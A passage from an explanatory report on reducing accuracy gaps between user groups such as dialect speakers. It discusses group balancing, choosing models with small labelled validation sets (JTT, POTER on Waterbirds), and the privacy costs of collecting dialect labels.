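| Shortcut and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, correct answer and the groups with the gap | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping the training data by the groups that showed the gap didn't close it, and made overall performance worse than ordinary training in ten of the 16 combinations of dataset and method. Grouping the data by the shortcut and the correct answer halved the gap, because it taught the models that the shortcut was unreliable.

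The experiment doesn't rule out balancing by dialect, because the groups with the gap were already equal in size and balancing them couldn't change the mix of data. A dialect that supplies 5% of the text may do badly because it is scarce, and then more of its text could help. It therefore makes sense to look for the cause first. If an abuse filter fails dialect speakers because it reacts to one word, the developer could balance comments by whether they contain that word and whether they are abusive, which requires no dialect labels. If the cause is unclear, using finer groups is fairly safe, since Alloula and colleagues found that splitting groups further made no significant difference.

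### Labels for choosing between models

Methods that train without group labels usually still need some labels to choose their settings. Liu and colleagues compared JTT models chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with models chosen by average accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on test data was 86.7% when models were chosen by worst-group accuracy and 62.5% when they were chosen by average accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, the figures were 81.1% and 40.6%. Choosing by average accuracy tended to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, which weaken the effect of the extra weights.

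Very few labels may be enough. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation photographs, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. The 119 would have included only about 13 water birds on land, which is far too few to measure accuracy precisely but enough to rule out a model that fails on most of them. Similarly, 50 dialect examples are enough to distinguish a model with 87% accuracy from one with 63%, but not from one with 84%.

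POTER needed few labelled examples too. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.9% with a reference set of 599 photographs and 89.8% with about 60. It reached 89.3% when Jo and colleagues used no group labels for training or for choosing settings. But the Waterbirds validation set has almost equal numbers of each bird on land and on water, so its creators had already used group labels to build it. A random sample of user texts, with 5% in a dialect, wouldn't help in the same way.

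### The privacy cost of labels

A record of someone's dialect can reveal their likely race, region or class. It could leak, or a company could later use it for advertising or pricing. Wu and colleagues note that survey participants may give false answers because they fear disclosure or discrimination, so asking everyone would create these risks and still produce some wrong labels. A dialect detector has both problems too, because it assigns people to a group without asking them and is often wrong.

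Collecting no group labels is also risky, because overall accuracy barely reflects a small group's errors, so a developer could easily overlook a large gap between groups. Dialect speakers would get worse results without being able to prove it, and if they stopped using the model, the gap could widen as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation.

The evidence on small labelled sets makes this conflict easier to manage. A developer can pay a few hundred volunteers to write and label questions in their own dialect, use those questions to choose between models, and store no group labels for anyone else. The volunteers may not be typical of all speakers, and a few hundred questions are too few to detect a gap of two or three points. But they would expose the large failures that do the most harm, and everyone whose dialect is on record would have agreed to it.
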